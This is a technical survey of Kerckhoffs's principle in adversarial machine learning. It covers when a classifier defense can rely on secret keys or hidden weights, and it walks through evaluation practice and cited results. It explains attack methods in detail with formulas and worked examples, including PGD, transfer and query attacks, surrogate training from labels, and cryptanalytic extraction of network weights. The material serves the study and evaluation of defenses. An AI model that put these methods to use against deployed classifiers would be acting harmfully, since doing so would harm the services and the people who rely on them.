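# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret-key defenses in adversarial machine learning

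## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and what counts as a legitimate secret?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key, a short value that its users can change. The opposite practice, relying on the opponent's ignorance of how the system works, is called security through obscurity. The principle has spread from ciphers to computer security in general, and from there to adversarial machine learning, the study of classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as photographs or files into categories) under deliberate attack. The usual attack is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong.

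Many defenses against adversarial examples keep something secret from the attacker, such as the model's weights (the numbers set by training), a preprocessing step, a random value, or the choice of which model produces the output. How much a defender should rely on a secret depends on whether it is more like a cryptographic key or a hidden blueprint.

### The rule and the reasons for it

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire*, which listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. By this he meant the material part of a system, its tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, and not the key. An army has to give this material to many people and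 can lose it in any engagement where one of them is present. On this ground alone he condemned the code dictionary that the French army then used. He also rejected a perforated plate for rearranging letters, designed by the Austrian colonel Fleissner, because it needed secrecy, although it seemed unbreakable to him. He knew of real losses. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

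A key escapes this objection because it is easy to change. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents can remember the key without written notes and replace it at will. He called this freedom to change keys essential, but in the same sentence warned that it was a deceptive advantage. An enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read every later message sent under the same key, and in the turmoil of a long campaign the planned change of key may never happen.

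His other argument concerned testing. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer deciphered it in a few hours. The ministry had discovered by accident that a cipher in official use was weak. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. He also thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that give away the keys of good ones.

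Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from the second and third requirements together that each secret in any security system is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

Claude Shannon gave the rule a mathematical form in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T_1, T_2, …, T_m. Key i, chosen with probability p_i, selects T_i, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = T_i M. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the family and the probabilities but not the chosen key. Secrecy comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen, because if the family had only one member, the enemy could apply the inverse transformation just as the intended reader does.

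Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he gave two answers. The first is that the definition already covers this case. An enemy who is unsure whether a message was encrypted with a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher can treat the type of cipher as part of the key and assign each type a probability. This uncertainty adds little security. A simple substitution cipher has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, which is 88 bits of uncertainty, while doubt among three types of cipher adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A hidden design therefore acts like a very short key that is awkward to change. Shannon's second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and hence safe, and also realistic in the long run, because a designer has to expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

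In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to shared computers and called it open design, one of their eight principles for protection mechanisms. They argued that a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a design. Keeping the keys separate from the mechanism lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without compromising it, and lets skeptical customers check it before relying on it. They also thought it unrealistic to try to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

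Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge an argument for secrecy in a footnote, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. They write that people used to military security often reject open design. These people generally accept that a mechanism must not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but they would still keep the design secret because doing so can make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk of getting caught. Saltzer and Schroeder present all eight of their principles as warnings that a design needs another careful look, not as absolute rules.

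### How attackers fool a classifier

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers requires a definition of what an attacker does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual one. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, a changed input x' is an adversarial example if D(x, x') ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y, where D measures the size of the change and ε is a small limit. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Other domains need other limits. For example, a malware author does not care how much of the file changes as long as the program still does its damage and the detector lets it through.

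An attacker who knows the weights can calculate which way each pixel should move to raise the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in that direction and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π replaces any image farther than ε from the original x with the nearest image within ε. PGD is the standard white-box attack, meaning one that uses complete knowledge of the model.

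An attacker without the weights has two main routes. One is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, runs PGD on it, and submits the result to the target. This often works because models that learned the same task from similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and improves them by watching the answers. If the target returns scores, the attacker can even estimate the gradient from them, one pixel value at a time:

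∂L/∂x_i ≈ ( L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

where e_i changes only value i and h is tiny. That costs two queries per value, so 6,144 queries for one full gradient on a picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Cheaper methods exist. Square Attack, for one, tries out random square patches and keeps those that help.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. Ideally it would be

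Pr[ f(x') = y for every x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε ]

over randomly drawn test inputs x and their labels y. Nobody can usually compute this for a large model, so researchers run attacks and count the survivors. The count is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason: the defender has to show that no attack works, and failed attacks are only indirect evidence of that. Random testing would be much weaker still. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure.

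Much of the field now measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts as two variants of PGD, Fast Adaptive Boundary, and Square Attack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. AutoAttack's settings are the same for every defense, which makes results easy to compare. For the same reason, AutoAttack alone does not meet the central demand of Carlini and colleagues, who want adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. They consider a test against non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use.

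### Two tests for a secret

An adaptive attacker needs to know the defense, so every evaluation raises the question of what can be kept secret. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs and hold that a defense's threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, should normally give the attacker complete knowledge of how the defense works. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even under a black-box threat model, where the attacker sees at most the model's outputs.

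They allow an exception for small secrets, on the model of encryption keys, and they ask the defender to justify each one. A secret generally has to meet two conditions:

- It must be replaceable. If it leaks, an efficient procedure must exist to generate a new one.
- It must be nonextractable. An attacker who may query the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret.

Their example of an acceptable secret is randomness that the defense draws afresh for each input. Suppose the classifier adds noise r to each image before classifying it, and draws a new r from a published distribution every time. The secret is then replaced automatically. Queries may reveal something about a past r, but the defense has already discarded that value, and it carries no information about the next one. So the secret passes both tests. The defense may still be weak, because the attacker knows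 the distribution and can look for an x' that works on average over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation.

Their example of an unacceptable secret is a single random vector v that the defender draws once and adds to every output of the network. The attacker sees g(x) = f(x) + v. Everything except v is public, so the attacker can compute f(x) at home, and then

v = g(x) − f(x).

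Suppose the network's own scores for three classes are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the deployed system returns (2.3, 0.1, −0.8). Subtracting the first from the second gives the secret vector v, (0.3, −0.4, 0.2), so a single query reveals the whole secret. The vector passes the test of replaceability, since drawing another takes no time, but replacing it hardly helps when one query is enough to recover each new vector. If the system returned only the name of the winning class, the attack would take longer, because each answer would yield only inequalities between the entries of v. The attacker could still narrow down the differences between the entries by choosing inputs near the boundary between two classes, and only those differences affect which class wins.

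Both tests leave questions open. A defender can replace a secret only after learning that it has leaked. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss mechanisms that reliably record a compromise but doubt that computers can guarantee such a record, since a clever attacker can erase the traces. It is also unclear what counts as "efficient" replacement. Generating a new encryption key takes a fraction of a second, but if a classifier has to be trained together with its key, a new key requires a new training run, which may take days for a large model. Kerckhoffs's doubt about changing keys in the field would then apply with some force.

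Taken literally, the demand that queries reveal no information is too strict even for ciphers. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English normally leave only one possible solution to a simple substitution cipher. Practical ciphers rely on the work needed to extract such information. Kerckhoffs's first requirement allowed for this by asking that a system be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It seems fair to read "nonextractable" the same way, as meaning that the answers should give an attacker no useful knowledge of the secret within the queries and computing available to them.

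### A game for keyed classifiers

The two tests evaluate only the secret. To evaluate the defense as well, we can use a game, a contest with fixed rules that cryptographers often use to define security. The version here is this reference's own and applies to a defense that transforms each input with a key before classifying it.

1. The defender draws a key k from a published distribution.
2. The defender publishes everything else: the classifier f with its weights, the family of transformations t_k, the measure D and the limit ε. The deployed system is g_k(x) = f(t_k(x)).
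3. The attacker receives an input x with true label y that g_k classifies correctly. The attacker may then send up to q inputs of any kind to g_k, choosing each in the light of earlier answers.
4. The attacker submits x' and wins if D(x, x') ≤ ε and g_k(x') ≠ y.

W(q) is the highest probability of winning that any attacker with a stated amount of computing can reach, over the random choice of key and input. Robust accuracy on the inputs that the system gets right without an attack is then 1 − W(q). W* is the same probability when the attacker also receives the key k. The secret's contribution is W* − W(q).

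Suppose W* is 0.95, W(0) is 0.40 and W(1000) is 0.93 (these numbers are invented). The key then helps a good deal against an attacker who cannot query the system, but hardly at all against one who can send a thousand inputs. If W* and W(1000) are instead both 0.40, the system is fairly robust, but its robustness comes from f and the defender could publish the key. Readers cannot distinguish these cases when a paper on a keyed defense reports only a single figure for robust accuracy.

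With q = 0, the attacker can only use a transfer attack. The natural way is to draw another key k', attack g_k' with PGD, and hope that the result also fools g_k. With larger q, the attacker can also use query attacks, or try to recover k and then run PGD. For a defense with fresh randomness, the rules must change slightly so that the system draws a new k for every query and another for the final x'. Even a good x' then wins only with some probability.

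In many keyed defenses the weights depend on the key, because the defender trains the model on images transformed with it. Publishing the weights in step 2 may therefore leak information about k. A designer can avoid this by keeping the weights secret too, but the secret is then many millions of numbers long.

### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

Shannon's enemy only intercepts cryptograms and analyzes them, but an attacker can also query a deployed classifier, and many services let anyone do so. Modern cryptographers accept a cipher only if it withstands tests against attackers who choose their own inputs. Designers of keyed classifiers have adopted the word "key" more readily than that standard of testing. Shannon proved that the enemy's average uncertainty about the key never increases as the enemy intercepts more material. Likewise, when a classifier uses a fixed key k,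 each answer on average reduces the attacker's uncertainty about k or leaves it unchanged.

A difference that I think matters more for judging defenses lies in what the attacker wants.

An enemy needs the key or something equivalent to read a message, but an attacker trying to fool a classifier needs only one x' that lands on the wrong side of a boundary, and an x' that works for most keys is enough. Suppose a system draws a key and then ignores it, so that g_k = f for every k. The key is replaceable and no number of queries reveals anything about it, so it passes both tests for a legitimate secret, yet the defense is worthless. Only the game measures whether a legitimate secret protects anything.

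Real defenses are closer to this extreme than ciphers are, because a classifier has to be accurate under every key, whereas decrypting a good cipher's output with the wrong key produces gibberish. The classifier's versions under different keys therefore have to agree on most ordinary inputs. If two versions are each right on 95% of images, both are right on at least 90%. Models that agree this much often agree on manipulated images too, though they don't have to, and an attacker can exploit the overlap without learning anything about k.

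A secret key can have a huge number of possible values and still offer little protection if different keys give nearly the same result. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that compares two representations of an image to decide whether somebody has tampered with it. One representation is made by rounding every pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret bit for each value decides whether to round down or up. At two decimals, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 2^3072 possible keys, which is far too many to guess. At four decimals, however, the rounding can absorb a change of at most 0.0018, according to the paper. That is half the widest gap between neighbouring primes, so two different keys can place the same pixel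 value at most about 0.0036 apart, which is less than one step of brightness (1/255, or about 0.0039). An attacker who invents a key would therefore get almost the same rounded picture as the defender.

This calculation suggests that keeping the bits secret contributes little at that resolution, so one would want to see the game's W* next to W(q). The calculation does not break the detector, though. Kaul and colleagues report strong results, including against adaptive adversaries, and the comparison between the two representations may well be hard to fool.

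### A rule for designers and a rule for evaluators

People use Kerckhoffs's principle both to design systems and to evaluate them, and disagreements about secrecy in machine learning are easier to follow when these uses are kept separate. Designers who follow the principle make security depend only on a small, changeable key, while evaluators who follow it give the attacker everything except that key.

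A company can follow the evaluator's rule without publishing anything. It can test its malware detector against attackers who have the full model, then keep the model private because privacy makes attacks harder. Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote describes this position. Kerckhoffs asked for more, at least from an army. He wanted the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only one that its schools could teach openly. In evaluation, the mistake would be to skip the test and report the detector's robustness against attackers who don't have the model. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

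Carlini and colleagues also insist that an attack paper stay within the defense's stated threat model. If a defense justifies its secret key by the two tests, an attack that starts from the stolen key does not break the defense, although the result is still worth knowing because it gives W*.

The value of a legitimate secret depends on why someone is measuring robustness. A secret is useful when the goal is to protect a system against real adversaries. Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons: to estimate how badly a system might fail in the worst case under natural conditions, and to track how far machine perception lags behind human perception. A secret doesn't help with either of these, because they don't involve an adversary.

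Kerckhoffs's principle is also applied outside image classification. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites it as a reason to assume that attackers know the details of a harmful-text detector. The paper also gives a practical reason, which is that the structure or source code of many detectors is public and attackers can infer or steal the rest.

Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, applied the principle to their own defense against a different threat, the leakage of private images through the power consumption of a chip that two customers share. The power consumed depends on the number of ones in each pixel value's binary form, so they replaced each value with a nearby value that has a different number of ones. In a first test, attack models trained on ordinary images misclassified several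 of the selected pictures, a result that on its own would have made the defense look promising.

Etim and colleagues then gave the attacker the mapping, which is the same for every image and can be reconstructed by anybody, and let the attacker retrain on images transformed by it. At the largest permitted change, the retrained attacker regained accuracy with every model architecture they tried. On the full validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the substitution also reduced the accuracy of the victim's own model more than that of the attacker's. They therefore call the substitution a preliminary obfuscation, not a robust defense. Their mapping is a case of Shannon's system with only one key, and for a robust defense they suggest transformations that are random or that vary with the input.

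## Can hidden weights protect a classifier?

Companies that run a classifier as an online service usually keep its weights secret. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) give two reasons: the weights are a trade secret, and people expect a model to be safer when outsiders cannot inspect it. In the second reason, the weights correspond to a cipher's key, and the architecture and training method correspond to its public design.

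### Weights as a key

Training starts from random numbers, so a defender can always create a new key (a different set of weights) by retraining on the same data. But training a large network can take months and cost millions of dollars, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*.

More seriously, replacing stolen weights often fails to restore security. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so an adversarial example computed on the old model often fools the new one too. A cipher with this property would let an enemy who stole last month's key keep reading much of this month's traffic.

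The same property helps an attacker who has never seen any version of the weights. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) paired 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms for each of several image benchmarks, giving 264 transfer attacks per benchmark. An undefended target correctly classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 80.4% of ImageNet images before the attack, and 0.0% of both under the most successful attack. An attacker has to pick a good combination, which may take a few trial submissions, but hiding the weights of an ordinary model evidently protects very little.

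Transfer also depends on how far the attack moves the image past the surrogate's decision boundary. If an attack stops as soon as the surrogate's answer changes, the image lies just across that boundary, and a slightly different model may still classify it correctly. Attackers who want transfer continue until the surrogate gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which requires a larger change to the image. Testing only with attacks that stop early can make a defense with hidden weights look much stronger than it is.

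### The MagNet case

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) was the most explicit early attempt to use hidden weights as a key. It leaves the classifier unchanged and puts autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, in front of it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images reproduces unusual images badly, so detectors reject an image when the autoencoder's copy differs too much from the original, or when the classifier's output changes too much between the two. For each accepted image, a reformer gives the classifier the autoencoder's copy, which should be closer to a normal image.

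MagNet did very well against attackers who knew the classifier but none of MagNet's parameters. Counting rejected adversarial images as successes for the defense, accuracy was above 99% for nine of ten attacks on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and above 75% for all ten on CIFAR-10. When Meng and Chen also gave the attacker the reformer's parameters, every adversarial example fooled it. They thought this was unavoidable because any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples and an attacker with full knowledge can look for them.

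They therefore proposed a gray-box attacker, who knows the defense's structure, training data and training procedure but not its parameters. Their argument came from cryptography. A good cipher is secure because it has many keys and the enemy can do no better than try them one by one. In the same way, a defender could train many autoencoders and draw one at random for each session or even each image. To keep them different, Meng and Chen added a term to the training loss that penalized resemblance:

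L(x) = Σ_i MSE(x, ae_i(x)) − α · Σ_i MSE(ae_i(x), average of all ae_j(x))

Here ae_i is the i-th autoencoder, MSE is the mean squared error, and α, which they set to 0.2, weighs diversity against faithful copying.

They trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and attacked each in turn. When the defender used the attacked autoencoder, accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1%. With any of the other seven, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When the defender chose randomly among all eight, it was about 81%.

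That last figure is almost exactly what we would expect from guessing, since seven eighths of 92.5% is 80.9%. The secret in this experiment was a choice among eight options, or three bits. If the defender draws again each time, an attacker who can resubmit the same image would succeed after about eight tries on average. Meng and Chen planned to make the collection larger and more varied, and a larger one would defeat guessing.

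The test was also easy on MagNet in another way. The attack could handle only one network at a time, so they removed the detectors. A high-confidence attack would have been unfair to MagNet without its detectors, so they set the attack's confidence to zero, which leaves images just across the decision boundary, where one would least expect them to transfer.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked the full defense without guessing anything. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of them among the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for images that fooled all 32 together. With R_j for their own reformers and D_j for their own detectors, they minimized

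‖x' − x‖² + c · Σ_j ℓ(R_j(x')) + d · Σ_j max(D_j(x') − τ_j, 0).

The first term keeps the change to the image small. In the second, ℓ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class the attackers chose. The third is positive whenever a detector's reading exceeds its threshold τ_j. The attackers set their own thresholds more strictly than the real defender would, rejecting 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%, so an image that passed their detectors had some margin on the real ones.

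The attacks succeeded against the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. MagNet provided some benefit by forcing the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The mean change, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, was 2.25 on MNIST, 37% larger than the 1.64 for an unprotected classifier, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, 50% larger than the 0.30 for an unprotected classifier. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.45 shifts each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. However, the attacker had not tuned the attack and had aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

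Meng and Chen made the analogy conditional on no attack being better than searching the keys, and that condition failed. Independently trained autoencoders are similar enough that one image can defeat nearly all of them, and a larger collection trained the same way would probably have the same weakness. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who claims gray-box security should at least test it with attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the defense. Attacks can also succeed without any knowledge of the defense, which *MagNet* had assumed would not happen. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes such attacks, which use a different measure of the size of the change to an image.

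### Building a surrogate from the target's answers

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed training data like the defender's. An attacker without such data can get the target classifier to label inputs and use those as training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to do this using only the labels the classifier returns.

1. Collect a small set S_0 of plausible inputs and choose an architecture suited to the task.
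2. Ask the target to label every input in the set.
3. Train the surrogate F on these labels.
4. For each input x, add a new one, x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)), where J_F(x) is the gradient of the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a step size.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

Step 4 places new inputs where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which is where its boundary most needs correcting. When Papernot and colleagues instead queried points chosen with Gaussian noise, the surrogate did not learn the task.

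Papernot and colleagues mainly targeted a digit classifier that a company called MetaMind trained on its servers from data they uploaded. They never saw its architecture or weights, and it was right on 94.97% of its validation images. One attack started from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Each round doubles the set of images, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The resulting surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on them. With simpler surrogates, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

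The attacker can easily reduce the number of queries by extending only κ randomly chosen inputs per round after σ normal rounds. Running ρ rounds from n starting inputs then takes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries instead of n·2^ρ. With n = 100, ρ = 6, σ = 3 and κ = 400, that is 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

These experiments are old and the tasks were easy. The changes were also large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person can still read a black-and-white digit after a change that size, but it is almost ten times the 8/255 common for photographs. In a test on a local target, 43% to 76% of examples transferred, depending on the surrogate's architecture, and the surrogate with the target's own architecture did best, although Papernot and colleagues say that the surrogate's architecture matters little. Hiding the architecture may lower the attacker's success rate, but by far less than the defender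 would need.

### Searching without a surrogate

A query attack skips the surrogate and works on the image directly. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, needs the target's scores but no gradients. It tries to lower the margin

L = f_y(x') − max_{k≠y} f_k(x'),

which is the score of the true class y minus the best score of any other class. The classifier is wrong as soon as L is negative. At each step the attacker picks a random square in the image, changes its pixels by the full amount that the limit allows, and queries the target. If L has fallen, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise discards it. The squares begin large and shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes, so the search starts with coarse changes and ends with fine ones.

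Suppose the target scores a picture of a cat 3.1 for cat and 1.9 for dog, so L, the difference, is 1.2. The first square changes the scores to 2.8 and 2.0, and the attacker keeps it because L falls to 0.8. The attacker discards the next square because it raises L to 0.9. After enough trials, the dog score exceeds the cat score.

This crude procedure works well. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best comparable attack of the time. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, 100 queries per image cut an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 36.6%, and 1,000 queries cut it to 0.2%.

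A service can block Square Attack by returning only the predicted label, because the attack needs scores. Other query attacks need only labels, though they usually take more queries. They start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it along the decision boundary toward the original image.

### Recovering the weights themselves

None of these attackers learns the weights. The weights are nonextractable only if queries can't reveal them, and queries can reveal the weights of a linear classifier. Lowd and Meek studied attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), with spam filters in mind, and the following example is similar.

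A service distinguishes two handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. It computes w·x + b and returns only the sign. The secret consists of 784 weights and b, but multiplying all 785 numbers by the same positive factor changes no answer, so 784 unknowns remain. The attacker takes one image from each class and queries the image halfway between them. Whatever the label, it shows which half of the line contains the boundary, and the attacker repeats the procedure on that half. Ten queries narrow the gap to 1/1024 of its original length. The point p found in this way satisfies, nearly,

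w·p + b = 0,

which is one linear equation in the unknowns. With 784 such points in general position, meaning that no equation follows from the others, the attacker can set b to 1 or −1 and solve for w. The cost is 784 × 10 = 7,840 label queries, plus a few to find starting images.

In two dimensions, if a linear classifier's boundary passes through (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.5) and b = −1, then 0.25·w_1 = 1 and 0.5·w_2 = 1, so w = (4, 2).

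Ten steps per point leave small errors, which solving the equations can magnify. Twenty steps per point reduce these errors by another factor of 1,024 and bring the total to 15,680 queries. If the service returned the value of w·x + b instead of its sign, 785 queries would be enough, because an all-zero image gives b and an image with only pixel i set to 1 gives b + w_i. An attacker who knows w can fool the classifier without further search. Changing every pixel by slightly more than |w·x + b| / Σ|w_i|, up or down according to the sign of w_i, moves any image x across the boundary, as long as no pixel hits black or white.

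A neural network is harder because its boundary bends, but most of the networks that researchers have extracted consist of linear pieces. Their neurons compute max(0, w·x + b), a function called ReLU, which is flat on one side of a kink and sloping on the other. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov exploited the kinks. Take a network with one hidden layer and a point x where exactly one neuron is at its kink. Let a be the weight with which that neuron feeds the output. Then for a small step h in pixel i,

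f(x + h·e_i) + f(x − h·e_i) − 2f(x) = h · a · |w_i|.

The linear terms cancel, leaving only the contribution of the neuron at the kink. If a = 2, w = (3, −1) and h = 0.01, changing each pixel separately gives 0.06 and 0.02, so the first weight is three times the second in magnitude. Changing both pixels together gives 0.04. Weights with the same sign would have given 0.08, so the signs must be opposite. The attacker finds kinks by moving the input along a line and noting where the slope of the output changes. After recovering a layer, the attacker can compute its effect and start on the next one.

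Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method to recover a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^−25 on any input. A deeper network with 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 (2^18.5) queries. They find the attack's success unsurprising, since nobody designs neural networks to withstand attackers who choose their own inputs.

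The measurements don't show which side of its kink a neuron is active on, so in deep networks their attack had to try all 2^n combinations for a layer of n neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) avoided this search with a method whose running time grows only polynomially. But the attacker still needed the exact numerical outputs, which few services return.

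Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first attack that needs only labels, but its running time was exponential. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report that it worked only on networks with up to four hidden neurons. Their own attack, published at Eurocrypt 2025, uses the shape of the boundary between classes, which consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a boundary point by binary search, walks along the surface until it bends, and measures the orientation of the two pieces that meet there. Two bends caused by the same neuron in different places normally determine its weights up to a factor. To find the side on which the neuron is active, the attacker walks away from the bend in both directions. The next bend due to a later layer tends to come sooner on the active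 side, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 such walks.

They demonstrated the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons that classified 52% of test images correctly. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours more. But this was a proof of concept. To save time, they computed the boundary's orientation from inside the model, assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers, and skipped sorting the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks.

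A rough calculation suggests that a real attack of this kind would need about 120 billion queries, which would take almost four years at 1,000 per second. Measuring one orientation takes about 3,071 binary searches for a CIFAR-10 image, with 20 queries per search. Each bend needs two orientations, and the sorting step would have had to compare about a million bends.

Ito, Miura and Todo have since reported in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a single neuron that is almost always active can halt the attack, and that finding inputs at which such a neuron switches becomes exponentially harder with depth. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same researchers recover the signs from measurements the attacker has already made, and present what they believe is the first complete extraction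 of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified digits or small pictures of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, although these inputs were random noise, not images.

As of late 2026, published label-only attacks have extracted networks with up to 96 hidden neurons without information from inside the model, but they cannot yet extract large modern classifiers. The attacks described here assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit arbitrary real numbers as inputs, and that the model computes with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per value, prevents the attacker from making the finest changes to an input. However, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and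 *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) target networks of unknown architecture, and Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented work at Crypto 2026 on networks whose neurons are not piecewise linear.

These limits are much more reassuring to a company guarding a trade secret than to one worried about adversarial examples, because an attacker who needs billions of queries to copy a network may need only a thousand to fool it.

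### The case for hiding the weights anyway

Sitawarin and colleagues accept most of this but still think defenders should rely on hidden weights. They argue that the white-box attacker is unrealistic and that preparing for one sacrifices too much accuracy. The usual preparation is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples computed against itself. On their benchmarks, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 to 18 percentage points, which few companies would accept. They would instead use measures outside the model to stop some attacks, such as secret weights, label-only answers, query limits and monitoring. They would then train the model only against the attacks that get past these measures.

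They think transfer attacks from public models are what get past these defenses. They assume an attacker who can use any public model for the same task and submit finished adversarial examples, but cannot train a model or run a query attack. They think this threat model fits tasks such as authentication or malware detection, where a single failed attempt may expose the attacker.

This attacker chooses from a finite list of pairs, each a public model and an attack algorithm, so Sitawarin and colleagues could treat the contest as a game with a payoff table. They first trained four defended models, each against PGD attacks generated from a different public model. A defender limited to these four does best by choosing among them at random with suitable probabilities, which gives an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single model trained against all four attacks at once did better, with accuracy between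 90.4% and 96.3% depending on the attack.

PubDef uses this second approach but chooses its source models carefully. How a public model was trained mattered most, so the defender takes one from each of four groups: ordinary models, two groups hardened against adversarial changes measured in different ways, and models hardened against natural corruption such as blur. Only three groups were available for two of the benchmarks. PubDef trains only against PGD, so its training included at most four of the 264 attacks in the test. The best of the other attacks lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the attacks used in training on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 points more on ImageNet.

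On ImageNet, PubDef was right on 78.6% of ordinary images and 63.0% under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 63.0% and 36.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. The CIFAR-10 results include query attacks as well:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | No attack | Strongest of 264 transfer attacks | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
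| Undefended model | 96.3 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 55.2 | 8.8 |

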